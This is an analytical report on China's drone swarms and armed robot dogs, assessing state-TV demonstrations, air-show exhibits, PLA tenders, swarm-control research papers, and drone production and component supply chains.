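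A genuine tender proves that an office had a need it was willing to advertise and thought an outside supplier might meet it. It often suggests that the office does not yet have the product in the form it wants. It can't prove that anyone can build the product, that the PLA signed a contract, or that a fighting unit received the product. An award notice also names a supplier and usually a price, but the supplier can still deliver late, badly or not at all.

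Other researchers cannot easily verify the PLA documents in the wish-list study, because they are no longer online and CSET chose not to cite them individually, given their sensitivity. Reuters had a similar problem when it investigated the PLA's use of DeepSeek, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had analysed several hundred PLA tenders, said the military was making more use of contractors that claimed to use only Chinese-made hardware. Reuters could not independently confirm this.

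Tenders tend to be more reliable evidence about parts than about performance. A buyer who specifies a chip generally wants that chip, but a request for a swarm that can choose its own targets may describe only what the buyer hopes for. Reuters found PLA affiliates asking for and using Huawei's AI chips, while Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA was still seeking advanced chips designed in the United States.

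A second order from the same unit, a contract for spare batteries or a course for operators would be better evidence of a working swarm, because offices rarely buy these for equipment they don't have. Neither of CSET's recent studies was designed to track a swarm through to such purchases, since one looked at who won contracts and the other at what the PLA had asked for.

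## Which drone swarms and robot packs has China shown?

Chinese arms firms and a PLA university have shown many real machines in public, mostly on state television and at the biennial Zhuhai air show. These displays are better evidence than patents or tenders because the hardware exists. But the owners choose the conditions and camera angles, and nearly every number comes from them or from the state broadcaster, CCTV.

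According to TWZ's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm*, CETC flew a swarm of nearly 120 small fixed-wing drones in June 2017. Four months later one of its subsidiaries, the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, flew 200. The test that made headlines in January 2026 involved "more than 200", so the number had hardly grown in eight years.

### Launcher trucks

In September 2020, the same subsidiary reportedly tested a truck that launches drones from tubes. The defence publisher Janes identified the truck in CETC's footage as a modified Dongfeng Mengshi, a six-wheeled armoured vehicle, with 48 tubes. Civilian helicopters released several more drones. The drones formed what Janes called a small swarm, sent pictures back to an operator and simulated an attack on a mock target.

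That truck looks like an early version of the launcher now called Swarm 1, or the High Mobility Swarm Weapon System. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that Swarm 1 can launch 48 fixed-wing drones at once and that it launched the drones in the 200-drone test. Curry credits Swarm 1 and its successor with launching "hundreds", but one truck can't launch that many. Four full trucks carry 192 drones, so a swarm of more than 200 needs at least five, which gives an enemy five trucks to find instead of one.

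### One soldier and 200 drones

CCTV broadcast details of that test, carried out by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, on 20 January 2026. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), who follow the PLA for the Asia Society, summarise the claims: one soldier can control more than 200 drones, which take off within a short time, divide tasks by algorithm, and switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strike.

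According to DroneXL (2026), the footage showed fixed-wing drones launching from several vehicles and researchers monitoring the status of many drones on one screen. The other claims about the test come from what the university told CCTV. One of its researchers, Xiang Xiaojia, said the drones could still plan their own routes and search an area when jammed. DroneXL thinks the test almost certainly took place in clear skies over ground the engineers had already mapped. It adds that "controlling" 200 drones here means setting goals and watching a screen.

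Many outlets soon carried the story, including Rediff in *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), but these reports are all based on the same broadcast, so they don't confirm one another. None gives the date or place of the test, or an independent count of the drones.

A more demanding test would be to remove 50 of the drones halfway through a mission and see whether the others took over their jobs. If they did, the group would be a swarm in the full sense. If not, it might be closer to "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says this term best describes current technology everywhere.

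### Atlas and Swarm-2

CETC's newer launcher, Swarm-2, debuted at Zhuhai in November 2024. It is part of the Atlas system, which also has a command vehicle and a support vehicle. On 25 March 2026, CCTV showed what it described as the first full demonstration of Atlas. CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the version for foreign broadcasters, includes a script and a shot list for its 79 seconds of video, so readers can check the script against the list.

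| Claim in the script | Shots that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Swarm-2 launches drones | The vehicle launching drones, and drones in flight |
| The system picks out a command vehicle from three similar targets | A screen with the chosen target, while an engineer says the swarm identified it |
| A drone hits the target | A drone striking the target |
| Each vehicle carries 48 drones | None that would establish the number |
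| One operator can control up to 96 | An operator at work, screens showing a swarm, and an animation |

The figure of 96 is the number of drones that two full vehicles carry. In September 2026, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* still described it as a figure CETC "claims".

The order of events is also unclear. In the script, the system finds the command vehicle and then opens the launcher. In the video, the engineer says the swarm itself has found the vehicle, so some drones must already have been in the air. Either a first group was launched to search, which would be a sensible way to use the system, or the editors rearranged the sequence.

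Picking the right target out of three is weak evidence of recognition, since a random choice would be right a third of the time. Army Recognition, a trade site, considers the demonstration more meaningful than a static display because it ran from reconnaissance to strike. That seems right, and most swarm footage shows less, but the demonstration involved only one target on a test range.

According to the script, Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds to keep them safely apart, so launching 48 drones takes 47 × 3 = 141 seconds. At an assumed speed of 30 m/s, the first drone could be more than 4 km away when the last leaves its tube. Unless the early drones circle until the others catch up, the swarm arrives in a long line and a defender can attack the drones one at a time. A second vehicle launching at the same time doubles the number of drones without adding to the launch time.

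In September, Liang reported CETC's own account of its progress, which is more cautious than the broadcast. CETC considers swarms of identical fixed-wing drones mature, including their formation changes, route planning and task sharing. Small targets against a cluttered background still cause trouble, as does coordination between machines in the air, on the ground and at sea. CETC also says engineers are still exploring "adaptive game optimization" against an opponent. The hawk-pigeon game belongs in that category, so these drones probably don't use the methods in the Journal's article to stay in formation.

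Some of the year's other displays had little to do with combat. Chinese weather researchers used drone swarms to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall in July, according to Liang. In November, *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm world record* (Hively, 2026) reported on a record for underwater drones.

### What ordinary units do

Footage of PLA units shows far fewer drones. On 4 January 2026, CCTV showed a navy unit in an exercise, defending itself against several attack drones that flew in very low. *Chinese drill against UAV swarm yields limited success*, by Kadidal, Pandey and Pardhi, describes an army drill held one August in which a swarm of at least 11 or 12 commercial drones attacked. The defenders needed both guns and missiles to destroy the swarm. A clip in China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed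 boat, but its caption doesn't mention a swarm.

Drones that play the enemy are poor evidence of what the PLA's own swarm units, if it has any, can do. Morris and colleagues still consider this training important because drone warfare is now part of the PLA's yearly requirements and no longer limited to one-off exercises. But the swarms of 96 and 200 drones came from a manufacturer and a research university. The August drill also suggests that smaller swarms can challenge conventional air defences.

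### The Jiutian mothership

A launcher truck has to drive close enough for its drones to reach the enemy. The Jiutian, or "High Sky", is a jet-powered drone that could carry the drones there by air. AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, developed it and gives its maximum take-off weight as 16 tonnes.

The Jiutian first flew on 11 December 2025 at Pucheng, in Shaanxi province. Zhao (2025), in *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight*, says the short morning flight tested the aircraft's overall design and basic performance. Kadidal, in *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight*, says CCTV broadcast video of the aircraft on 12 December. In the video, the Jiutian takes off, flies over the airbase with its wheels down and lands.

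It does not release any small drones. The picture of a swarm launch in TWZ's *China's High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025) is a rendering from state television. AVIC says the bay in the aircraft's belly can hold more than 100 small attack drones or loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it.

The Jiutian could plausibly carry the weight of 100 drones, since it can lift 6 tonnes, which allows up to 60 kg for each drone, including the racks. Releasing them is harder, because each drone has to get clear of the fuselage, start flying and find its neighbours at 108 knots (200 km/h), the slowest speed TWZ gives for the aircraft. Kadidal and TWZ both call the 7,000 km range a ferry range, which normally means full fuel tanks and no weapons, so a Jiutian full of drones would not get as far.

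At the 2024 Zhuhai show, the bay was labelled "Isomerism Hive Module" in English. Isomerism is a chemistry term, but here it probably translates *yigou*, which can also mean "heterogeneous". If so, the sign meant a hive for drones of different types. CETC describes such mixed swarms as unfinished.

It is unclear who wants the aircraft. The Aviationist (2025) found little information about PLA interest and suggested that AVIC might mainly be hoping for exports. It also suggested that the aircraft displayed in 2024 may have been a mock-up. Kadidal noticed that it and the aircraft that flew both had the number 004, and concluded that they were the same. The matching numbers aren't proof, but they make a mock-up less likely.

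### The robot wolves and their makers

The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the armed four-legged robots in Beijing's parade of September 2025 weigh about 70 kg. CCTV presented them as an upgrade of earlier robot dogs that would replace soldiers in life-threatening situations. Both To Vima and the Journal name China South Industries Group as the maker.

Other reports, including Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article, credit a different company, China North Industries Group (Norinco), the country's largest maker of land weapons. Norinco offers foreign buyers three models: Yuxue for attack, Anying for reconnaissance and Jidi for carrying supplies. Both companies may have built robot wolves, or the product may have changed hands. The government split off China South Industries' car business in 2025, and a Norinco expert,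 Ben Chi, now describes the robot wolves at the 2024 air show as the forerunners of Norinco's latest ones.

In November 2024, the month of the Zhuhai show, the PLA also issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together for threats and clear explosives, according to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times and Calcalist. Reuters could not establish what became of the tender. The timing suggests that the PLA wanted capabilities the robots at Zhuhai did not yet have, or at least offers from other suppliers.

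### What they carry and how soldiers steer them

Wu Zhehua, Guo Miao and colleagues (2026) quote Ben on the equipment in *China's Robot Wolves Have Evolved Again!*, a state radio report in Chinese. Cameras at the front look for targets, and laser scanners around the body map the surroundings. The weapon mount can hold an automatic rifle, rockets or a small missile. China.com's *Chinese Robot Wolf Pack Appears at Zhuhai Airshow* (2026), a blogger's article in Chinese, adds that the scouts have thermal cameras and radar and can supposedly identify targets several hundred metres away, and that the supply robots carry 20 kg of ammunition.

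The most detailed claims about how the robots work together come from a CCTV documentary series, *Unmanned Competition*. According to eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog 'Wolf Packs' for AI Warfare*, the robots share a sensing network that acts as a "shared brain", and they make decisions together. The pack includes a scout called Shadow and another robot called Polar. Those names match Norinco's Anying ("dark shadow") and Jidi ("polar region"), so the pack on television was probably the one Norinco sells.

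"Shared brain" could simply mean that when one robot spots a gunman, the position appears on the others' maps, and a person may still choose what each robot does next. 3DTested's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* reports that the robots coordinate directly with each other but doesn't explain how. According to EMSNow's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*, one soldier can steer the whole group by voice or with a special glove, among other means. Curry says the robots fan out to intercept targets in a way inspired by wolf packs. None of the other accounts connects their software with research on wolves, and "wolf" may be little more than a product name.

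There is less evidence from exercises. Curry writes that China has increasingly shown the robots in exercises, but gives no unit, date or result. A personal newsletter, *RoboWolf*, describes a PLA video from March 2026 in which all the main versions operated together in public for the first time. It calls this a significant leap in military doctrine, but a video of robots moving together can't establish that. A manual, a training schedule or a unit assigned to use them would be evidence of doctrine.

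### Batteries, open ground and radio

Legs use a lot of energy. Engineers measure this by the cost of transport, the energy a machine uses per metre divided by its weight. Suppose a 70 kg robot has a cost of transport of 0.8 and a battery of 1.5 kWh, or 5.4 million joules. These are invented but reasonable figures. It can then walk

5,400,000 / (0.8 × 70 × 9.8) ≈ 9,800 m

on flat ground, or a little under 5 km out and 5 km back. With another 20 kg of ammunition on its back, the total falls to about 7,700 m. Cameras, laser scanners and radios reduce it further, and so do stairs.

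At the Zhuhai show that opened on 7 December 2026, Norinco presented a "wolf den", an uncrewed wheeled vehicle that carries several folded robots. Zheng (2026), in *Robot Wolves Upgraded!*, a Chinese state radio report, says the vehicle can drive itself a long way into a dangerous area and release the robots there. The robots then go where a wheeled vehicle can't, into alleys and ruins and up steps. China Youth Daily's *Uncrewed Equipment Becomes "Star Exhibit"* (2026), also in Chinese, describes the den as the size of a shipping container and says some of its robots are suicide models, which don't need battery power for the return trip.

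A container-sized vehicle is much easier to find and hit than a robot, and losing it early would mean losing the whole pack. The robots are also exposed, because crossing 300 m of open ground at 2 m/s takes two and a half minutes, and a 70 kg machine with motors, a battery and a gun has little weight to spare for armour. A robot without hands can't clear a jam in its own rifle.

Legged robots are most useful in places where radio works poorly. Zheng says people in the rear command the robots as a group, but concrete walls and rubble weaken the signal. If the link fails inside a building, the robot must stop, retreat or continue on its own. A drone overhead would help by relaying the signal, as long as the drone survives.

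### Wolves and drones together

Norinco's displays in December 2026 show what China South Industries' plan to combine robot wolves with aerial swarms might look like. Zheng reports that the "wolf den" vehicle has an optional "beehive" setup, which carries long-endurance drones and small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching the view from the drone's camera. Zheng does not describe robots and drones from one den working together.

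Other vehicles at the show already carry drones. Legal Daily's *A Close Look at the Air Show's "Uncrewed Army"* (2026), a China News Service report in Chinese, describes a tracked launcher with dozens of light loitering munitions, which supposedly find and attack targets on their own at ranges of ten-odd kilometres. It also describes an eight-wheeled vehicle with three boxes of small drones. The demonstration footage shows drones inside one of the boxes. The vehicle has five antennas, which an observer thought might be for steering it, controlling the drones, receiving satellite signals and sending back data, all links that an enemy can attack.

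The robot wolves performed on 2 December, before the official opening. Several walked in a column carrying different loads while a commentator explained that scouts, shooters and supply robots were advancing together. China.com called this the first public showing of a pack, but Ben recalls three wolves (a leader, a shooter and a helper) performing together at the 2024 show. Walking in a column is relatively easy for a group of robots, since each can follow the one in front.

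Norinco's new humanoid "robot soldier" can crawl, place explosive charges and lead several robot wolves as an "acting commander", according to China Youth Daily. *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, notes that China had just announced export restrictions on legged robots, which could limit foreign orders for the humanoid. It also quotes Collin Koh, a security scholar in Singapore, who said of the Chinese military's new systems in general that "integration is the unknown".

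The most ambitious exhibit was an "autonomous uncrewed platoon", in which a dozen or so people use consoles in vehicles and special glasses to direct more than a hundred air and ground machines. That is about five to ten machines per person, if there are about a hundred machines. CETC claims 96 per person for Atlas, and the defence university claims more than 200. The difference may be due to the ground robots, which have to find a way around walls that drones can fly over. Or Norinco may have counted everyone the system needs, while CETC and the university counted only the person at the screen.

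## Do the algorithms work on real drones?

A few of the algorithms work on real drones. Since 2025, researchers have flown groups of two or three drones outdoors that chase or surround a moving target, and a single interceptor that can reach a dodging aircraft. The hawk-pigeon results all come from simulations, so they are still open to Justin Bradley's objection in the Journal's article that the hard part is realistic combat with real drones.

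In the September 2026 article that Liang reported on, CETC named five capabilities a swarm needs in battle and assessed China's progress on each. The problems it admitted are more informative than the successes.

| Capability | What CETC says works | What CETC says is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover by themselves from losses, broken links and interference | The same for mixed swarms when an enemy blocks signals |
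| Situational awareness | Drones combine their data to sort targets, spot camouflage and fix positions | Small targets against a cluttered background |
| Planning and decisions | Formation changes, routes and task sharing in large fixed-wing swarms | New tactics and adapting to an opponent |
| Carrying out the mission | Fast launch, reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment | Working with machines on land and at sea, and with other services |
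| Learning | Improvement through reinforcement learning and practice against opponents | Learning without human help while in use |

CETC counts recovery from electromagnetic interference as mature, but later in the article it says jamming resistance needs breakthroughs. It also criticizes duplicated projects and hype in the industry, and asks for more realistic drills. Liang's account includes no test results for any of the five items on the list.

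*Architecture and key technologies of intelligent cooperative IOODA technology system*, a Beihang-led review (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), divides the problem differently, into communication between the drones, shared perception, shared understanding of the situation, joint planning, and joint guidance and control, in that order. An error at an early stage affects every later one. A simulation that gives every drone correct data can skip the first three stages, but it then tests only planning and control. The hawk-pigeon game is mainly a test of this kind.

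### Exact positions and still air

Simulated drones usually receive the exact position and speed of every other drone, as Allen's guards do. A real drone has to estimate its own position from satellites, cameras or laser scanners, and get its neighbours' estimates by radio. Suppose two drones are 4 m apart and each estimate can be wrong by 2 m along the line between them. Their software could then place them anywhere from 0 to 8 m apart. The flocking equation might make them swerve away from each other unnecessarily, or drift together when they should separate.

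Timing errors cause similar trouble. A target flying at 30 m/s moves 3 m in a tenth of a second, so two drones whose clocks differ by that much may report one target as two. *Interference management for UAV swarms*, a Chinese review (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2025), lists such mismatches among the errors that disrupt a swarm's perception. It also lists drifting sensors, bad weather and false targets planted by an enemy.

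Many models also leave out the wind. In the earlier example, an attacker 600 m from a base flew at 20 m/s, and a defender leaving the base at 30 m/s met it 360 m out. With a 5 m/s wind at the attacker's back, both aircraft would fly at 25 m/s over the ground. They would still meet after 12 s, but only 300 m from the base. The attacker would also need just 24 s to reach the base instead of 30, so the defender would have less time to spare if it took off late.

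van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, took wind into account when they trained a neural network to fly an interceptor drone. They measured how their aircraft behaved in three test flights, but the resulting model fitted some of the forces poorly, especially the sideways ones. Instead of perfecting it, they varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30% during training, so that the network would learn to fly a whole range of slightly different aircraft. Engineers call this domain randomisation. It works only if the real aircraft falls somewhere within the range.

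Simulations also often treat drones as points that can't collide. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included collisions in its simulations of two drones chasing a third around a circular arena. The team, at the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, compared a learned policy with two sets of written rules inspired by animal groups, Angelani's and Janosov's. When all the drones had the same top speed and the arena was empty, every method caught the evader every time. With nine obstacles, the learned policy succeeded in 95% of runs, Angelani's rules in 85% and Janosov's in 82%.

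Computing power may be the easiest of these gaps to close. Li and colleagues' policy ran on a compact PC with a laptop-type processor aboard each drone, and took about 4 of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision. A metaheuristic needs more computation. The Beihang target-defence search, with 20 pigeons and 120 iterations, tries up to 2,400 candidate answers. To finish in 100 milliseconds, it would have only about 42 microseconds for each one, which is enough to calculate a short formula but not to simulate even a brief fight.

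### Seeing the target

In most simulated chases, the pursuer receives its target's position too. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor had to find its target with a single camera instead. When they began flying at an airfield in the Netherlands, they soon found it too difficult to test the whole system at once, mainly because of perception. The interceptor had to be facing the target before the network could take over. The recognition software also did worse than they expected, particularly from behind, where an aeroplane's very thin outline is easy to lose against a cluttered background.

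The team therefore began with virtual targets. A program calculated where an imaginary aircraft would appear in the camera's picture and passed that position to the network, so recognition could not fail. The first targets stood still and later ones moved. After the network had intercepted both kinds, the team sent up a real target, a second model aircraft that flew a rectangular course at 90 m while a pilot added evasive turns. The network eventually intercepted manoeuvring aircraft in real flight. These tests pitted one interceptor against one target, and the team trained more than 120 networks during the work.

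Their simulation already used less favourable assumptions than most. The chance of recognising the target in any one video frame fell from about 73% at 50 m to 18% at 300 m, mostly because the target looks smaller from further away. In a camera like theirs, a target 1.7 m wide is about 38 pixels wide at 50 m but only 6 at 300 m. A lens with half the field of view would roughly double those pixel widths, but a dodging target would leave the picture sooner.

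The work on eagle and fruit-fly eyes that Duan Haibin described in July 2025 addresses this kind of trade-off, which is part of the difficulty Bradley raised half a year later. An eagle has small areas of extremely sharp vision, which help it pick out distant prey. A fruit fly's eye has only about 800 facets, so its picture is coarse, but it covers a very wide field and responds quickly to movement. A drone with both kinds of vision could notice something moving at the edge of its view and then examine it closely. Inbox.lv's summary includes no results from this work. Even with better vision, a drone would still have to tell which side another drone is on, which matters in a fight between two swarms of similar machines.

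A swarm can improve its chances of spotting a target by pooling what its drones see. If each of five drones has an 18% chance of spotting the target in a given frame, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is about 63%. But five drones looking from the same side at a grey aircraft in front of a grey hill are likely to miss it together. A drone that spots the target must also tell the others, normally by radio.

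### When the radio fails

Jamming is radio interference that can cut a drone off from its operator, from satellite positioning or from the other drones. A swarm that loses contact with its operator can carry on with its last orders but can't receive new ones, including an order to stop. Without satellite positioning, each drone's estimate of its own position gradually drifts unless it can correct the error with a camera or laser scanner. If the drones lose contact with each other, they can no longer coordinate as a swarm.

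Jamming usually cuts the links between neighbouring drones last, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of distance. If a jammer 2 km away transmits at the same power as the drones and their operator, a neighbour's signal from 100 m away arrives 400 times stronger than the jamming, while the operator's signal from 10 km away arrives 25 times weaker. This favours distributed methods, such as that of Ruan and colleagues, over methods in which one computer collects every drone's position and sends back commands.

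A swarm may also split into groups that each function well. For example, six defenders facing six attackers might split into two groups of three that can't communicate. If both groups follow the same rule and go for the three most threatening attackers, each of those attackers will have two defenders after it and the other three will have none.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish jamming, which drowns out a signal, from deception, in which an enemy sends false signals. A drone can detect a dead link and switch to a backup plan, but it may treat a forged position as genuine. They also point out that problems in communication, perception and control add to one another. For example, a drone that loses its satellite position will send its neighbours wrong information over a working link.

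Communication links between drones can fail even without enemy interference. *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits*, a Beihang study by Yang, Du and colleagues, describes how buildings in a dense city block signals between drones surrounding a fleeing target. The drones' picture of the scene then fluctuates, and their strategy becomes less effective.

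Simulations often leave all this out or use a simple cut-off, so that messages arrive instantly and in full within a certain distance and never beyond it. Real links tend to get worse gradually, with messages arriving late, incomplete or out of order.

### The "100 percent kill rate"

In May 2026, a Chinese paper on swarms with poor radio links attracted headlines around the world. It came from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, another of the Seven Sons, and appeared in China's leading aeronautics journal. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations*, call their method HG-STR, for "heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning". Its abstract doesn't mention animals. In outline, it works like this:

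1. Each drone builds its own graph, a network of points and connections, from what it can currently observe. The points are of three kinds: drones, moving targets and areas to search.
2. A neural network works out how the points relate to one another, treating each kind of connection differently.
3. A memory keeps earlier observations, so that the drone doesn't change its plan every time a target drops out of view.
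4. When drones are in contact, another learned component selects the most useful information to combine, since the links can't carry everything.
5. An upper level chooses a target or search area and decides how many resources to commit. A lower level turns the choice into commands.

In the last step, the HG-STR network scores each item on the current list, however long it is, so it can still choose when targets appear or disappear during a battle. An ordinary network has a fixed number of outputs, so one built to choose among 8 targets can't choose among 11.

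Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulated missions to find and strike targets in several areas. Its task completion rate was 37.14% higher than that of traditional rules. It made each decision in milliseconds, while an optimiser that plans for the whole swarm at once took seconds. It still succeeded in 94% of tasks when the drones' radio range was severely limited.

News reports such as SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) attribute a "100 percent kill rate" in simulations to the researchers, but the abstract does not contain that figure. Both 100% and 94% could be right if the swarm destroyed every target when its links were good and did slightly worse when they were not. In that case, 94% is the better measure of how it copes with jamming. It's also unclear how well the traditional rules performed. If HG-STR completed every task, they completed either 63% or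 73%, depending on whether the 37.14% is a gap in percentage points or a relative improvement.

No drones flew in the study. According to SOFX, the researchers left "real-flight verification" and fitting the algorithm onto small airborne computers to future work, so the millisecond decisions were probably made on a more powerful machine than a drone would carry. The team also wants the method to handle delayed signals and corrupted data as well as lost communications. This suggests that the simulation mostly cut links entirely, which is the easiest kind of failure to handle because a missing message contains no errors.

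News retellings were more dramatic. The phrase "find and kill them all" in IBTimes UK's headline, *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, comes from an unnamed defence expert in Beijing who spoke to the South China Morning Post. DroneXL began by reporting that the team said it had "built a drone swarm", but later in the article correctly called the work a published algorithm. It also described radar sites and terrain as points in the graph, but the abstract lists only drones, targets and search areas.

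DroneXL nevertheless gave a sensible assessment, dismissing the 100% figure as noise but taking the aim seriously. Jamming has been a cheap and reliable way to stop drones for years, and software like this could make it less effective. The 94% figure is some evidence that a swarm can be trained to tolerate very short radio range. It would be much stronger evidence if the simulated enemy had also tried to deceive the drones.

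### Opponents and walls

Most pursuit methods depend on predicting where the target will go. *Countermeasures against uncooperative drones based on swarm encirclement* (2025), from Beihang and the Tianmushan Laboratory, describes a method that predicts an intruder's path as a smooth curve and steers a formation of drones to capture the intruder. The method worked in simulations with various obstacles, but an intruder that turned sharply would leave the predicted curve. *Hierarchical planning and control for multi-UAV cooperative encirclement in complex environments* (2026) names inaccurate prediction of the intruder's path as one of the main difficulties in surrounding it.

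Li and colleagues' simulations give an idea of what happens when an opponent is faster than the designers assumed. The table shows how often the pursuers, whose top speed was always 0.8 m/s, caught the evader in an empty arena.

| Evader's speed | Angelani's rules | Janosov's rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 m/s | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 m/s | 0% | 67% | 100% |
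| 1.4 m/s | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The performance of the animal-inspired rules collapsed, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Li and colleagues had tuned the rules for an evader moving at 0.8 m/s and did not adjust them afterwards, whereas they trained the learned policy against faster and faster evaders. New settings might recover much of the lost performance. However, a real enemy's speed wouldn't be known in advance, so the results are still a warning about any method with fixed settings.

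The learned policy also used the arena's walls. Li and colleagues found that it had learned to corner the evader against the edge, since two slow drones can't catch a faster one in open sky. Obstacles also helped the written rules. Against an evader at 1.4 m/s, Angelani's rules never succeeded in the empty arena but succeeded in 55% of runs with nine obstacles, because the obstacles trapped the evader.

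Such arenas are common in this research. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) also uses a bounded space, with pursuers that are typically slower than the evaders. Drones attacking a base have to approach it eventually, but they can retreat and try again, or wait until the defenders' batteries run down. They can't do either in an arena with walls and a time limit.

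Opponents that learn can exploit weaknesses in the simulation. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pursuers tried to avoid crossing the arena's boundary, and the evader quickly learned to stay safe by flying close to the walls. The researchers added a buffer zone along each wall and penalised only the evader for entering it. This produced the agile dodging they wanted to study, but no real enemy would follow that rule. They acknowledge that this and their other assumptions, including that the drones don't have to detect the target, limit the practical relevance of the results.

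### What has flown outdoors

In 2022, a team at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning. Each drone carried its own camera and computer. The flight was a landmark because many earlier swarms had needed either routes calculated in advance or outside equipment to track the drones. The drones had to avoid the bamboo and each other, but they did not face an opponent.

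*Cooperative Circumnavigation for Multi-Quadrotor Systems via Onboard Sensing* (2025) added a moving target. Three drones formed a triangle around a remote-controlled robot dog and stayed with it even when something blocked their view. When the researchers simulated the failure of one drone, the other two moved to opposite sides of the robot and kept following it. The 200-drone demonstration on state television included no test of this kind, although recovering from one loss in a group of three is much simpler than reassigning the jobs of 50 drones. The researchers could not measure positions precisely outdoors, so the flights are better evidence that the method works than of how accurate it is.

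Li and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to pursue a target that tries to escape, then flew it outdoors without retraining. Two pursuers chased one evader among real obstacles, approached it from two sides and surrounded it without a collision. Li and colleagues describe this chase in detail but don't give a success rate for the outdoor flights.

They had also made the task easier. The walls were virtual, a circle with a radius of 9 m that a program added to the laser scanners' readings. The pursuers did not have to recognise the evader, because they took its position from an estimate that all the drones shared. An enemy drone would not contribute to such an estimate. By CETC's measure, the flight therefore tested planning, but it tested situational awareness only for obstacles. Van Hamersveld and colleagues tested recognition of a real target, but with a single interceptor, so they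 did not test coordination.

Speed is another large gap. In Li and colleagues' training, the pursuer is limited to 0.8 m/s, slower than walking pace. Their policy makes ten decisions a second, so the drone travels at most 8 cm between decisions. At 20 m/s, the attacker's speed in the earlier example, it would travel 2 m, which is farther than the 1.4 m at which their simulation counts the evader as caught. It would also cross the whole arena in less than a second.

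## How many drones can China build, and at what cost?

To win "through quantity", as the PLA authors want, China needs factories as well as algorithms. Chin wrote in January 2026 that Chinese factories can make a million or more cheap drones a year, compared with tens of thousands in the United States.

*Drones*, a paper for RUSI, supports the American half of that comparison (Tollast, 2025). It puts the combined output of three leading US makers at about 48,000 multirotor drones a year in July 2025. Multirotor drones fly on several propellers, as quadcopters do.

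A million drones is probably too low an estimate for China if it includes the simplest models. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) attack drones in 2025, and BGR reports that 88.9% of the parts in Ukraine's drones come from China. Even if Ukraine got only half that number, Chinese factories must have made parts for roughly two million drones, and making the parts is harder than assembling them.

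Tollast also mentions a reported Chinese order for a million drones by 2026. The source is a defence blog from December 2024, and even if the order was placed, the drones may not all be delivered.

### A million of what?

Prices vary widely between types of drone. The first two rows below use Tollast's figures. The third is LUCAS, an American long-range attack drone that US Central Command has priced at about $35,000. It is included because the prices of similar Chinese drones are not public.

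| Type | Price of one | Reach | Price of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV attack drone with Chinese parts | under $500 | 5–20 km | under $0.5 billion |
| Quadcopter with a thermal camera | about $5,000 | about 30 minutes' flight | $5 billion |
| Long-range fixed-wing attack drone | about $35,000 | hundreds of kilometres | $35 billion |

A million FPV drones would cost about 0.2% of a $250 billion defence budget, and a million long-range drones would cost 14%. China could easily afford the FPV drones but would have to give up a lot to buy the long-range ones. Chin's word "cheap" suggests that the million are mostly small drones.

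Some large figures are for drones in use, not drones made. DJI, the Shenzhen company that dominates the civilian market, said in late 2024 that 400,000 of its agricultural drones were working around the world, but it built those over several years.

Estimates of China's market share also cover different kinds of drones. Tollast gives about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones, including components. BGR cites an American industry association's figure of roughly 90% for consumer drones. Margaronis and Policarpo (2026), in *As China Builds Up Drone Capability, Taiwan & U.S. Struggle to Catch Up*, quote nearly 90% for commercial drones, with DJI alone at nearly 70%. All three estimates are plausible, but they are weak evidence about fixed-wing munitions, which armies buy directly from arms makers.

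### Motors, magnets, batteries and cameras

China's hold on components may matter more than its share of finished drones, because American and European factories depend on them too.

Small drone motors need strong permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, and China produces around 90% of the world's neodymium. One expert told Tollast that a buyer could insist on magnets from outside China, but "at ten times the cost".

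Drones need only small quantities of these magnets, however. If each of a drone's four motors contains 15 g of magnet, a million drones need 60 tonnes. Tollast expected European factories to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025, enough by weight for 33 million drones, but the first orders were going to carmakers. Drone makers outside China are short of magnets mainly because they are small customers competing with big ones.

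A hobbyist can build a motor easily enough, but Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is building 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable price. He said Chinese manufacturers had spent 30 years getting better at this.

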